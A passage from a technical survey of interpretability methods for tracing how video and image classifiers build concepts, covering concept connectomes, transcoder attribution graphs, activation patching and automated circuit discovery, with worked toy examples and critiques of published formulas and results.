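| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

The movement features mattered most only in VideoMAE, even though the dataset's classes depend heavily on frame order. The ball videos may have missed the movement features that these classes need. Li and colleagues also suggest that the classifier may combine static features from different frames, as a probe on top of DINOv2 must do.

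An analyst might therefore trace "pushing something from left to right" and find only "hand on the left" and "hand on the right" in the last layer. The path could still be correct and the model could still be using the movement, if the classifier's output depends on which of the two was active first. To see that order in a path, the analyst has to record when each unit was active as well as how much it contributed.

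## Measuring which earlier concepts build a later one

VTCD could not show whether TCOW's target concept draws on its earlier concept for distractors, which requires measuring the link between the two. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) proposed such a measure in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* and tested it only on image classifiers. A VCC is a graph for one class. Its nodes are concepts from several layers, and its weighted links run from earlier concepts to later ones and from the last concepts to the class logit.

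### From segments to concepts

To build a VCC, Kowal and colleagues take 50 images of a class and cut each one into segments, working backwards from the last chosen layer. In that layer, they group neighbouring positions with similar activity. They then use each group as a mask for the layer before and look for smaller groups inside it. For example, a picture of someone washing their hands might first split into a person at a sink and a tiled wall. In the layer before, the person-at-a-sink segment might split further, separating the hands from the tap.

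They then set everything around each segment to zero, resize the cut-out to the network's input size, and run it through the network up to the layer that produced the segment. This second run removes the influence of the rest of the picture on that layer's activity. Averaging the activity over all positions gives one vector per cut-out. K-means groups the vectors from all 50 images into 25 clusters per layer, and the centres of the clusters with enough images become that layer's concepts.

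A cut-out, such as a wheel on a black background, looks unlike most training images, so the network may respond to it differently than to a wheel on a truck.

### The link weight

To measure a link, the method first finds a direction for the earlier concept. It trains a linear classifier on the earlier layer's activity to separate the concept's cut-outs from random images. This direction is the vector v, which is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

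The method then takes the cut-outs of the later concept, whose centre is q. For each cut-out x, it calculates whether a small step along v in the earlier layer j would bring the activity in the later layer l closer to q:

`S(x) = −∇ ‖f_l(f_j(x)) − q‖ · v`

Here f_j(x) is the activity in layer j, f_l computes layer l's activity from it, and the gradient is taken with respect to layer j. The link weight is the share of cut-outs with a positive sensitivity:

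`e = (number of cut-outs with S(x) > 0) / (number of cut-outs)`

The paper prints the sensitivity without the minus sign, although it describes positive values as moving closer. Its pseudocode also counts sensitivities above 1, whereas the formula counts those above 0. Anyone who reimplements the method should try it first on a small network with a known answer.

Suppose the later concept "washing" has its centre at (3, 1) and one cut-out has an activity of (2, 1), so the distance between them is 1. If a step along "water" raises the first value at a rate of 0.5, the distance shrinks at that rate and S is 0.5. If a step along "tiles" lowers the first value at a rate of 0.2, S is −0.2.

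The weight counts only the signs. In this invented example, 45 of 50 cut-outs have a positive sensitivity for each of three earlier concepts:

| Earlier concept | S in 45 cut-outs | S in the other 5 | Link weight | Average S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.79 |
| Soap | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| Towel | 0.01 | −3.0 | 0.9 | −0.291 |

All three links would look equally strong in the graph, though soap has almost no effect on the later concept and a towel has a negative effect on average. Publishing the average sensitivity beside each weight would show these differences. The sensitivity is also a gradient, so it describes how the later concept would respond to slightly more water, even in cut-outs that contain none.

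### Why 0.5 is the zero point

A weight of 0.5 means that steps towards the earlier concept move the activity towards the later one as often as away from it. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep only the links whose weights differ significantly from 0.5. The test is two-sided, so it also keeps weights well below 0.5. A weight of 0.1 means that the earlier concept pushes the activity away from the later one in 90% of cut-outs. The graphs use darker lines for higher weights, so this consistent opposition appears as a faint line that a reader could easily mistake for a weak connection.

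VCC can also miss a real link because it measures distance to a centre. Suppose a later unit depends on water alone, and its activity in four cut-outs is 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the centre is 3. More water brings the first two cut-outs closer to the centre and moves the last two further away, so the link weight is 0.5, as if water had no influence. In general, if a step has the same effect on every cut-out and their activities spread evenly around the centre, about half the sensitivities will be negative. A weight far from 0.5 requires some unevenness, for example a ReLU that blocks the step in some cut-outs.

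The last links, from concepts to the class, avoid this problem because their weights measure how often a step raises the logit, which has no centre to overshoot. In four-layer graphs of ResNet50, the average weights of the links leaving each layer were, in order, 0.41, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.92. Kowal and colleagues attribute the higher weights near the output to features being more class-specific there. The switch from distance to logit could explain part of the final jump, but it can't fully explain such high values, since a ResNet50 trained to match images with text averaged only 0.63 on its last links.

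### Tests of the concepts and the paths

To test the concepts, the researchers subtracted them from the network's activity:

`z ← z − ε · q / ‖q‖`

They did this for 50 classes of the image dataset ImageNet, with one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, and increased ε step by step. Accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This is evidence that the concepts matter to the model, but the test doesn't involve the link weights. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because in a layer with hundreds of channels they usually have little in common with the activity that real images produce, while a concept's centre is an average of such activity. Subtracting concepts from other classes would be a harder test.

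The test of the links uses average path strength. For a concept with P paths to the class, each containing L links, it is

`APS = (1/P) · Σ_p [ (1/L) · Σ_l e(l, p) ]`

Kowal and colleagues compared the strength of a concept's paths to a class with the sum of the class logits the network outputs when given each of the concept's cut-outs alone. The two were positively correlated in both convolutional networks and transformers. Cut-outs of concepts with strong paths to "tow truck" thus tend to get higher "tow truck" logits.

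That correlation between concepts and the output could arise even if many of the links in between were wrong. The sum of logits also grows with the number of cut-outs when most of the logits are positive, which favours common concepts. The researchers did not cut a link in either test to see whether the later concept weakened.

Path strength is also a poor measure of a single path. A path with link weights of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5, the same as a path with two weights of 0.5, even though one concept in the first path mostly opposes the next. For a single path, the lowest weight is worth reporting alongside the average.

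### Tow trucks and a misread tricycle

A VCC for "tow truck" in the convolutional network VGG16 covers all 13 convolutional layers. The paper enlarges three parts of it:

```
class "tow truck"
├─ tow trucks                                layer 13
└─ road, trees, people or the towed car      layer 13

wheel on the road                            layer 9
├─ wheels                                    layer 8
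└─ asphalt                                   layer 8

green and brown oriented pattern             layer 2
├─ oriented patterns                         layer 1
└─ brown                                     layer 1
```

These combinations at three depths are plausible, but they don't form one continuous path, so they don't show that the brown pattern contributes to the wheel or the wheel to the truck. The top of the graph is informative on its own, because both the truck and the surroundings have strong links to the class.

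This division into foreground and background was typical. In graphs that covered every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer. Kowal and colleagues interpret this as many shared low-level features giving way to a few specific ones. The exact numbers depend on the method, which chooses the number of segments by a silhouette score and discards small clusters. They acknowledge that choosing the number of segments differently could produce different graphs.

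The weights of the last links varied more in the transformers than in the convolutional networks. For the class "tow truck", over half the late concepts in ResNet50 covered background, but only one did in the transformer MViT. One class isn't enough to show that the two architectures generally differ in how much they rely on background.

A VCC describes a whole class, but can also help diagnose a single error. In one example, ResNet50 classified a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The researchers built graphs for both classes, segmented the picture, and matched each segment to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts. The background and the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. The picture also lacked children, which appear among the tricycle concepts.

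The hood is a plausible cause of the error, and the graph shows the depth at which it begins to resemble part of a rickshaw. But the matching measures how similar activities are, not how they affect the logits. Painting over the hood and running the picture again would show whether it caused the error. In another case, where the network mistook a church for a vault, the same procedure pointed to the door frame.

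### The cost, and what a video version needs

On one NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card, a VCC for one class takes about 15 minutes with four layers and about 36 hours with all layers. At those rates, the 400 classes of Kinetics-400 would take 100 hours or 600 days, not counting the extra computation that video requires. An analyst would have to choose a few classes and layers, and Kowal and colleagues offer no method for choosing the layers.

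VTCD's tubelets and concepts could serve as the nodes of a video version. To add the links, one would have to adapt several steps:

- **Masks.** Segments from a later layer have to be stretched over time as well as space before they can guide the segmentation of an earlier layer.
- **Cut-outs.** A moving hand on a black background has an artificial moving edge. Enlarging the cut-out separately in each frame would also keep the hand in the centre and erase its movement across the picture.
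- **Random clips.** These replace the random images. They should contain about as much movement as the concept's clips, or the classifier may learn to separate moving from still scenes.
- **Averages.** Averaging a tubelet's activity over time would merge "hand approaching" with "hand leaving" if their activities differ only in order.

The random clips should also have tubelet-shaped masks. In the image version, the concept examples are cut-outs on black, while the random examples are ordinary images from a dataset, so the direction v may point partly towards "mostly black". A video version could have the same flaw.

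### Transcoders and links with a size

An attribution graph gives each link a size as well as a sign. The method comes from research on language models, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it in detail. Its units are the features of a transcoder. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the vector that goes into an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. If source feature s and target feature t belong to the same token, the link from s to t is

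`A = a_s · (d_s · e_t)`

where a_s is the activity of s, d_s its decoder vector and e_t the encoder vector of t. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, only a_s depends on the input, while the product of the two vectors is fixed. This gives transformers something like the fixed weights between channels that the back-step uses in 3D networks.

To include links between different tokens, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at their values on the input and extend the formula to `a_s · (d_sᵀ J e_t)`. The matrix J describes how the frozen heads and the residual stream carry a change from one token to another. With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between two features is linear, so the links into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold.

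The transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output is never perfect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines the error term as the difference between the MLP's real output and this reconstruction. Adding the error term back makes the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on the input being traced. The graph shows these errors as nodes with outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node stops there.

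A toy "washing" feature could have these sources:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Moving water | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Tap | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry towel | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

These links, unlike VCC weights, show that hands matter more than twice as much as the tap and that a tenth of the total is unexplained.

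In real graphs, the unexplained share can be much larger. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input instead of ending in an error node. For one prompt, the score was 0.37 with an ordinary transcoder for each layer and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the paths, from an average of 3.7 links to 2.3 in another example, because one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates. As a result, the graph may omit steps that the model takes.

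They also tested the links by removing one feature and measuring the change in another. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. This is stronger evidence than VCC's correlation with logits because it concerns pairs of features inside the model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the graph's simplified model pointed in much the same direction as those in the real model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

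### Attribution graphs on images

Image transformers also have MLPs, so the method carries over. How well it works depends on how closely a transcoder can imitate them. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of the image encoder in CLIP. These explained between 85% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with them, without any error terms, and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes:

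| MLPs replaced | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.4% |
| Last 5 of 12 | All | 80.4% |
| Last 9 of 12 | All | 75.4% |
| All 12 | All | 68.9% |
| All 12 | Classifier token only | 80.9% |

The loss comes from the patch tokens in the early layers, where small errors accumulate. The features for edges, textures and object parts should also be there, so a graph built on these transcoders would be least trustworthy in its early layers.

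Chatzoudis and colleagues assign credit to whole layers rather than drawing links between features. Removing the most credited layer's contribution to the final MLP output lowered accuracy on the same 100 classes from 80.5% to 74.9%. On another dataset, COCO, it made almost no difference (43.3% to 43.0%), so high credit did not consistently predict a substantial loss of accuracy.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced links between features to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract words, such as a burning face for "angry". Starting from the word's logit, they followed all positive links back through the transcoder features and gave each feature a score called MassFlow. The logit has a MassFlow of 1, and each node divides its score among its sources in proportion to their positive links. In one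 path for "bang", features for black strokes fed into features for a bright cartoon style, which fed into a feature for lettering and then the logit.

The circuits were checked by adding noise to the features on the strongest paths. With fairly strong noise on features that carried half the MassFlow, the probability of the right word fell by a factor of more than seven. The same noise on a matched random set of features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. This shows that the selected features matter together, but it doesn't test whether the strokes act through the lettering, because the noise was added to all the selected features at once.

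The main text describes no error nodes, so MassFlow looks more complete than it is. In the toy table, the positive links without the error node add up to 2.9, which would give hands 41% of the credit, water 41% and the tap 17%. Apart from rounding, these shares add up to 100% however much the transcoder misses. The negative link from the towel also disappears. Ding and colleagues do acknowledge that information outside the circuit contributes. To restore the logit almost fully, they had to add 3–4% of the features outside the circuit, chosen for their high activity.

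Two other works apply attribution graphs to models that combine images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces answers by Gemma-3-4b-it, which reads images and text, and leaves the final selection of the circuit to human experts. It defines the graph's nodes as token embeddings, features and logits, again without error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces models that generate images from text. In one of these models, features chosen through the graph corrected a habitual colour better than features chosen because they were active at the same time. This supports choosing features by their links rather than by joint activity, although the intervention still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

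None of these four works traces a video classifier, whose graphs would be far larger. With 2,048 tokens, 12 blocks and 100 active features per token in each block, a single clip would produce about 2.5 million feature nodes. For text, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps at most the 7,500 most influential nodes. Ding and colleagues reduce the number by averaging each feature's activity over all patches of an image. Averaging over all patches of a video would discard the order of events, so averaging within a tubelet and a short span of frames would be a better compromise.

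Frozen attention is a more serious limit for actions. The graph shows what a head carried from one token to another and how much this added to later features, but not why the head matched those two tokens. A model could recognise "pushing something from left to right" largely by matching the same object across frames. In that case, the path would be missing the features that made the match possible.

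## Tracing a path by swapping activations between two clips

In activation patching, an analyst runs the model on two clips that differ in one respect, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Later layers recompute their activity from the patched value, so a patch can change which tokens a later head attends to. An attribution graph with frozen attention cannot show this change. However, the result reflects only the difference between the two clips. If both clips show the same sink, the traced path omits it even if the model relies on it.

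### Copying one component's activity

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a study of robot-control models, describe the usual procedure. For video it looks like this:

1. Run the clean clip, which contains the feature under study, and store the activity of every component.
2. Run the corrupted clip, which lacks the feature, and record the output.
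3. Run the corrupted clip again, but replace the activity of one component with its stored activity from the clean run.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

With M for the chosen output, the effect of a component with activity a is

`effect = M(corrupted run with a ← a_clean) − M(corrupted run)`

Dividing the effect by M(clean run) − M(corrupted run) gives the share of the difference that the patch recovers. Suppose the lead of "washing hands" over "washing dishes" is 3 in a clean clip and −1 in a version with the hands edited out. If copying one attention head's output raises the lead from −1 to 1, the patch recovers 2 of the 4 points, or 50%.

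An analyst can also copy corrupted activity into the clean run, and this can give a different result from copying clean activity into the corrupted run. In a toy model, the clean clip activates a hands unit and a water unit, and the corrupted clip activates neither.

| The score requires | Recovery from copying clean "hands" into the corrupted run | Loss from copying corrupted "hands" into the clean run |
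|---|---|---|
| Both units | 0% | 100% |
| Either unit | 100% | 0% |

Patching in one direction only would miss the hands unit in one of these models.

Patching the same token at different layers can show where information moves. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this in an image transformer trained to count objects, using a picture of two objects, A and B, and a picture of A alone. Copying B's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1. Object A was in both pictures, so its token must have carried information about B by then. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that answer questions about images. On some tasks, patches to the image tokens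 stop having an effect after a certain layer, because the text tokens now carry the information. In simple recognition, the image tokens matter at every layer.

The output must come after every component under test. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) added a direction for physical plausibility to a video model, one layer at a time, and read the result at layer 5. The reading flipped in 25% of cases when the direction was added at layers 0 to 5, and never when it was added at layers 6 to 11. A change at layer 6 or later cannot affect a reading at layer 5, so the test cannot show whether the later layers matter, although the paper takes this pattern as evidence that the effect belongs to layer 5 and earlier.

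### Making the second clip

The choice of second clip determines which parts of the path can appear.

| Second clip | What stays the same | What patching can trace | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed | Background | The object and its movement | A cup may now move without a hand |
| Background replaced | People, objects and their movements | The scene | Artificial edges around the people |
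| One frame repeated | Everything visible in that frame | Movement, and anything visible only in other frames | A stillness that few real clips have |
| Frames reversed | The content of every frame | The order of events | Impossible events, such as water rising into a tap |

The first of these contrasts can miss a shortcut based on the scene. If a model recognises swimming from the pool, removing the swimmer leaves the pool in both clips, so patching reveals little. Replacing the pool instead would show the shortcut.

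*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied video-language models, which feed video features into a language model that answers questions. The researchers removed an object by replacing the tokens covering it with an average image embedding. In one model, replacing about 354 object tokens cut accuracy on open questions to 17.3% of its original level, while replacing 500 random tokens left it at 93.3%. Part of this gap is due to question selection, because the researchers had kept only questions that the model got wrong when they masked the object. In a more informative follow-up test, they put the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", in place of the removed tokens, and accuracy recovered to 82.9%. The removal had therefore mostly taken away the object's identity, which a single word could supply.

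They also changed the order of frames, using questions the models had answered correctly:

| Model | Neighbouring frames swapped | Frames shuffled | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 97.0% | 79.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6% | 89.1% | 79.4% |

Both models clearly respond to order. Reversing a clip can change the correct answer, so the low scores for reversed clips do not necessarily mean the models are confused. For example, if someone opens a box and then picks up a book, the reversed clip shows these actions in the opposite order.

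Reversing a clip also complicates patching. The content of frame 1 moves to the time position of frame 16, so almost every token differs between the runs, even in a model that ignores order. Copying a token from one run to the other then replaces one frame's content with another's. Patching the classifier token avoids this mismatch because that token has no position in the clip.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, used much more closely matched pairs of possible and impossible clips, which differ only at a single "breakpoint" frame where, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, a linear readout barely separated them in the early layers, but reached about 85–95% accuracy around a third of the way through the encoder. That depth may be a good place to start patching such a pair, although a successful readout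 doesn't show that the model uses the information.

An analyst can also let an algorithm generate the second clip. *Back to the Feature* (Garcia-Peraza-Herrera, 2025) generates a video close to the original that the classifier labels differently. The classifier guides the search, so the edit is sure to affect its output. But the analyst doesn't choose what changes, and has to work out afterwards whether it was an object, a movement or both.

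### A strike and a gutter ball

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) applied activation patching to ViViT, a 12-block video transformer trained on Kinetics-400. One clip shows a bowling strike, and the other shows a ball rolling into the gutter. The model classifies both as "bowling", with logits of 17.0 and 16.5.

With so little difference between the class scores, patching has almost nothing to recover at the output. Chereddy instead traced the difference between the two runs' internal activity:

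`Δ = activity in the strike run − activity in the gutter run`

The path therefore leads back from this difference in the last block rather than from a class score. If Δ represents the outcome of the throw, the path explains how the model distinguishes a strike from a miss, but not why it outputs "bowling".

Chereddy first tried two simpler methods. In the strike clip, the attention of one head in layer 10 followed the ball and then jumped to the pins, while in the other clip it covered the gutter and later the untouched pins. A linear probe separated the two runs perfectly at every layer, starting with layer 0, but Chereddy recognised that it was detecting superficial differences, as it could with almost any two clips.

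The length of Δ was more selective. It rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the model amplifying an outcome signal. The paper calls this an increase of over 300%, but 250 is about 3.3 times 75, which is an increase of about 233%. Blocks also add their outputs to the residual stream, so the difference between any two clips may grow with depth. Measuring the length of Δ between two strikes by different bowlers would show how much it grows when the outcome is the same. Dividing the length of Δ by the length of the activity would also help.

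The effect of a difference in activity on the output also may not be proportional to the size of the difference. Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing a direction in a robot's instructions, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on one model's output but barely changed the overall geometry of its internal activity.

The model's outputs for the two bowling clips differ below the top class. "Throwing ball" has a logit of 9.0 for the strike and 6.4 for the gutter ball, so "bowling" leads it by 8.0 for the strike and 10.1 for the gutter ball. Some of Δ may therefore reflect evidence about "throwing ball" rather than a hidden representation of the outcome.

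Chereddy then zeroed the 10% of tokens (313) that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as strong evidence that the outcome circuit works independently of the classification, but measured only the class scores, not whether the strike–gutter difference survived. The remaining 90% of tokens were enough to keep the "bowling" logit nearly unchanged, perhaps because they still show the lane.

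### Whether attention gathers and MLPs compose

For the main experiment, Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. Δ_patch is the change this caused in the last layer's activity. The recovery is

`recovery = (‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ‖) · sign(Δ_patch · Δ) · 100%`

The paper reports these values:

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
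| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the MLPs compose it into the concept of success. The MLP has a higher percentage than attention in all seven layers except layer 10, but the averages are 50.5% for the MLP and 45.5% for attention. This is a small gap on which to base two different roles, especially with only one pair of clips.

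The recovery formula is a bigger problem. It compares only the lengths of the two changes and uses their directions only for the sign. If Δ is (10, 0) and a patch changes the activity by (0.1, 10), the patch has moved the activity almost entirely in an unrelated direction. The lengths are practically equal and the dot product is slightly positive, so the formula gives a recovery of 100%. A measure that counts only movement along Δ gives 1%:

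`(Δ_patch · Δ) / ‖Δ‖² · 100% = (0.1 × 10) / 100 · 100% = 1%`

The real patches may be much better aligned with Δ than this, but the published percentages can't show whether they are. Patching in activity from an unrelated bowling clip would be a useful comparison. If that also scored around 45%, the formula would be measuring disturbance in general.

The 14 percentages add up to about 672%, so they are not shares of the signal. One reason the total exceeds 100% is that the lengths of changes in different directions add up to more than the length of their sum. If Δ were the sum of 14 equally long changes at right angles to one another, each would be 27% as long as Δ, for a total of 374%. The percentages also overlap. A patch at layer 4, for example, changes the inputs of all later blocks, so its recovery includes some of their effect.

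The same overlap undermines the claim that attention gathers evidence and MLPs compose it. An MLP's output in the strike run depends on what earlier attention blocks brought to its tokens, so copying that output brings in the gathered evidence along with whatever the MLP did with it. Attention outputs likewise depend on earlier MLPs. A direct test would copy an attention block's output from the strike run while holding the later MLPs at their gutter-run values. If attention does gather evidence for the MLPs to compose, the copied output should then produce little recovery.

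Chereddy acknowledges that the findings come from one pair of clips and one model, and that the circuit may depend on features of these clips, such as background textures. Chereddy still regards the result as proof that hidden knowledge can exist in a classifier. The result does prove that two clips with the same label can have different internal activity, but showing that the difference represents success would require the same direction to separate strikes from gutter balls in other clips.

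### From components to links

Copying a component's output changes what every later component receives, so to trace a single link, the analyst changes what only one of them receives. Suppose a head that detects hands feeds two MLPs, and the lead of "washing hands" in the clean run is 3.0. Giving the head's corrupted output to only the first MLP lowers the lead to 1.2, while giving it to only the second lowers it to 2.9. The path then probably runs mainly through the first MLP. Patching the head as a whole would not show this difference between the MLPs.

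Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method from language-model research, repeats this test throughout a model. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the output, works back towards the input, and removes connections that are unnecessary for the task. The remaining connections form a circuit.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to image transformers and called it Vi-CD. They applied it to a ViT-B classifier trained on ImageNet and to OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. For each class they used 128 correctly classified images. The corrupted counterparts come from a dataset in which a segmentation model finds the object and an inpainting model replaces it with plausible background.

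The components are attention heads and MLPs, and each link is one component's contribution to another's input through the residual stream. The patched input to component v is

`in_v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(clean) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(corrupted) ]`

where r_u is what component u adds to the residual stream, and i_uv is 1 if the link from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if not. Vi-CD tries removing one link at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold, the link stays out for the rest of the search.

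Read literally, Vi-CD's formula uses r_u from the ordinary clean run, so only links directly into the logits could affect the result. A reimplementation instead needs each component to recompute its output from its own patched input, as in ACDC. The threshold rule in the appendix is also reversed, keeping links whose effect is below the threshold and pruning those above it.

To limit the search, Żukowska and colleagues give all heads in a layer one shared input. With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, this cuts the number of possible links from more than 11,000 to about 2,000. Because the input is shared, a circuit can't show that one head in a layer used a link and another didn't.

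### What the image circuits recovered

On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all of the model's accuracy on the target class with roughly 200 links, fewer than 10% of the total. Related classes had similar circuits. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many more links with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most resembled those for rifles.

The remaining 90% of links, however, still carried activity from the inpainted picture, which contained the background. The circuit is therefore sufficient to restore the object's effect while the rest of the network processes its surroundings. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps background shortcuts out of the circuit. It is a drawback for someone investigating static bias, who may be looking for those shortcuts.

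The accuracy figures also cover only images of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score perfectly on zebras. In a further experiment, the combined circuits of two classes could tell those classes apart without additional training, which offers some reassurance.

In the strongest causal test, the researchers traced circuits for typographic attacks, in which text added to a picture makes OpenCLIP name the wrong object, and then suppressed the attack's direction in the activity of the components that feed the circuit. With large text, the attacks' success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The same intervention on random links was much less effective.

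Repeated searches return overlapping but not identical circuits. Żukowska and colleagues ran the search on different sets of 128 images from one class and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of links in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of 200 links each, an overlap of 0.7 means about 165 shared links. A core of 34.5% of the links appeared in at least 90% of runs. Links from attention heads were the least stable, and using more images increased the overlap.

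Redundancy can cause such variation, as in the earlier toy model with two interchangeable heads for hands. If the search tests the first head's link first, removing it changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second head's link is then necessary, so the search keeps it. Testing the links in the opposite order would keep the first head's link instead. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that in language models, changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. A single circuit is therefore weak evidence that the links outside it are unused.

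### Estimating patches with gradients

Vi-CD has to test every link at least once. With about 2,000 links and 128 images, that means about 260,000 image runs for one class. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate that needs two forward passes and one backward pass:

`estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a`

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this formula to links, using the gradient at the later component's input and the difference in the earlier component's output.

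Like gradient times activation, this estimate can fail when the output does not change linearly. In the earlier moving-water example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), let x be 0 in the corrupted clip and 2 in the clean one. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 2, but y rises only from 0 to 1. EAP-IG reduces such errors by using integrated gradients, which sample the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

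In the tests on image transformers, EAP did little better than removing links at random. EAP-IG did better, but needed about ten times as many links as Vi-CD for comparable accuracy. Using 3, 5 or 10 intermediate points made little difference. In the language models tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG needed only 1.5 to 5 times as many links as ACDC. But when limited to the size of ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) attributes EAP's weakness to its linear approximation, which can miss interactions between components.

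Gradients give a reliable shortlist for patching in some models but not in others. Wulff and Cangelosi compared effects estimated from gradients with effects measured by patching in two robot-control models that take camera images and instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. For changed directions in the instructions, several layers of π0.5 had estimated effects near zero but strongly negative patched effects, so a gradient-based shortlist would have missed them. Before relying on a gradient ranking, an analyst should therefore patch a random sample of components as well as the top-ranked ones.

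### What a video version would require

Chereddy names automated circuit discovery on a larger sample of Kinetics-400 as the next step, but nobody appears to have published such a link-by-link search on a video classifier. Some of the software already exists. Żukowska and colleagues built their EAP comparisons on the toolkit from *Prisma* (2025), which supports video.

The closest experiments on video use coarser interventions. In V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues suppressed the local processing of certain attention heads about a third of the way through the encoder. Performance on physics and temporal tasks fell substantially, while image classification hardly changed. This shows that the heads matter specifically for processing over time, but it doesn't show which later components use their output.

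*From Vision to Language* (2026) comes closer to cutting links by preventing selected parts of the text prompt from attending to the video tokens in two video-language models. For questions about causes and spatial relations, a similar layer-by-layer progression appeared whether or not these routes were blocked. This suggests that no single blocked route was essential to the progression, though information may have travelled through other parts of the prompt.

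Instead of removing components, Zhang and colleagues amplified the output of heads that spread their attention widely over time, one group of layers at a time. In the best result, Qwen2.5-VL with 16 frames rose from 73.6% to 76.0% on a test of temporal understanding. The same setting gained only 0.8 points with 32 frames, and one other model lost accuracy in most layer groups. The largest gain is probably somewhat overstated because they chose the best layer group using the same test.

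A full link search on video would first need convincing pairs of clips. To make them, an inpainting model would have to remove an object, its shadow and its reflections from every frame without causing flicker. If the object is a hand pushing a cup, the model would also have to remove the cup's movement, or the corrupted clip would still contain much of the action. Frozen and reversed clips are far easier to make, and for classes such as "pushing something from left to right" they better isolate the motion that defines the class.

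Computation is the other obstacle. ViViT has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so the simplified graph would again have about 2,000 links. But each clip has about 3,100 tokens, while the OpenCLIP model uses 50 per image. Processing a clip would therefore take more than 60 times as much computation as processing an image, and the computation for attention grows faster than the number of tokens.

Each of those 2,000 links would also cover the whole clip, so a circuit could show that a head feeds an MLP, but not whether the information concerned the start or end of the action. Dividing the clip into eight time spans and patching each separately would raise the number of links to about 16,000. Even then, a head's output in the last span could combine information from all eight. To trace a hand's earlier position through that head, the analyst would also have to patch separately what the head receives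 from each span.

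## Deciding whether a unit stands for an object, a scene or a motion

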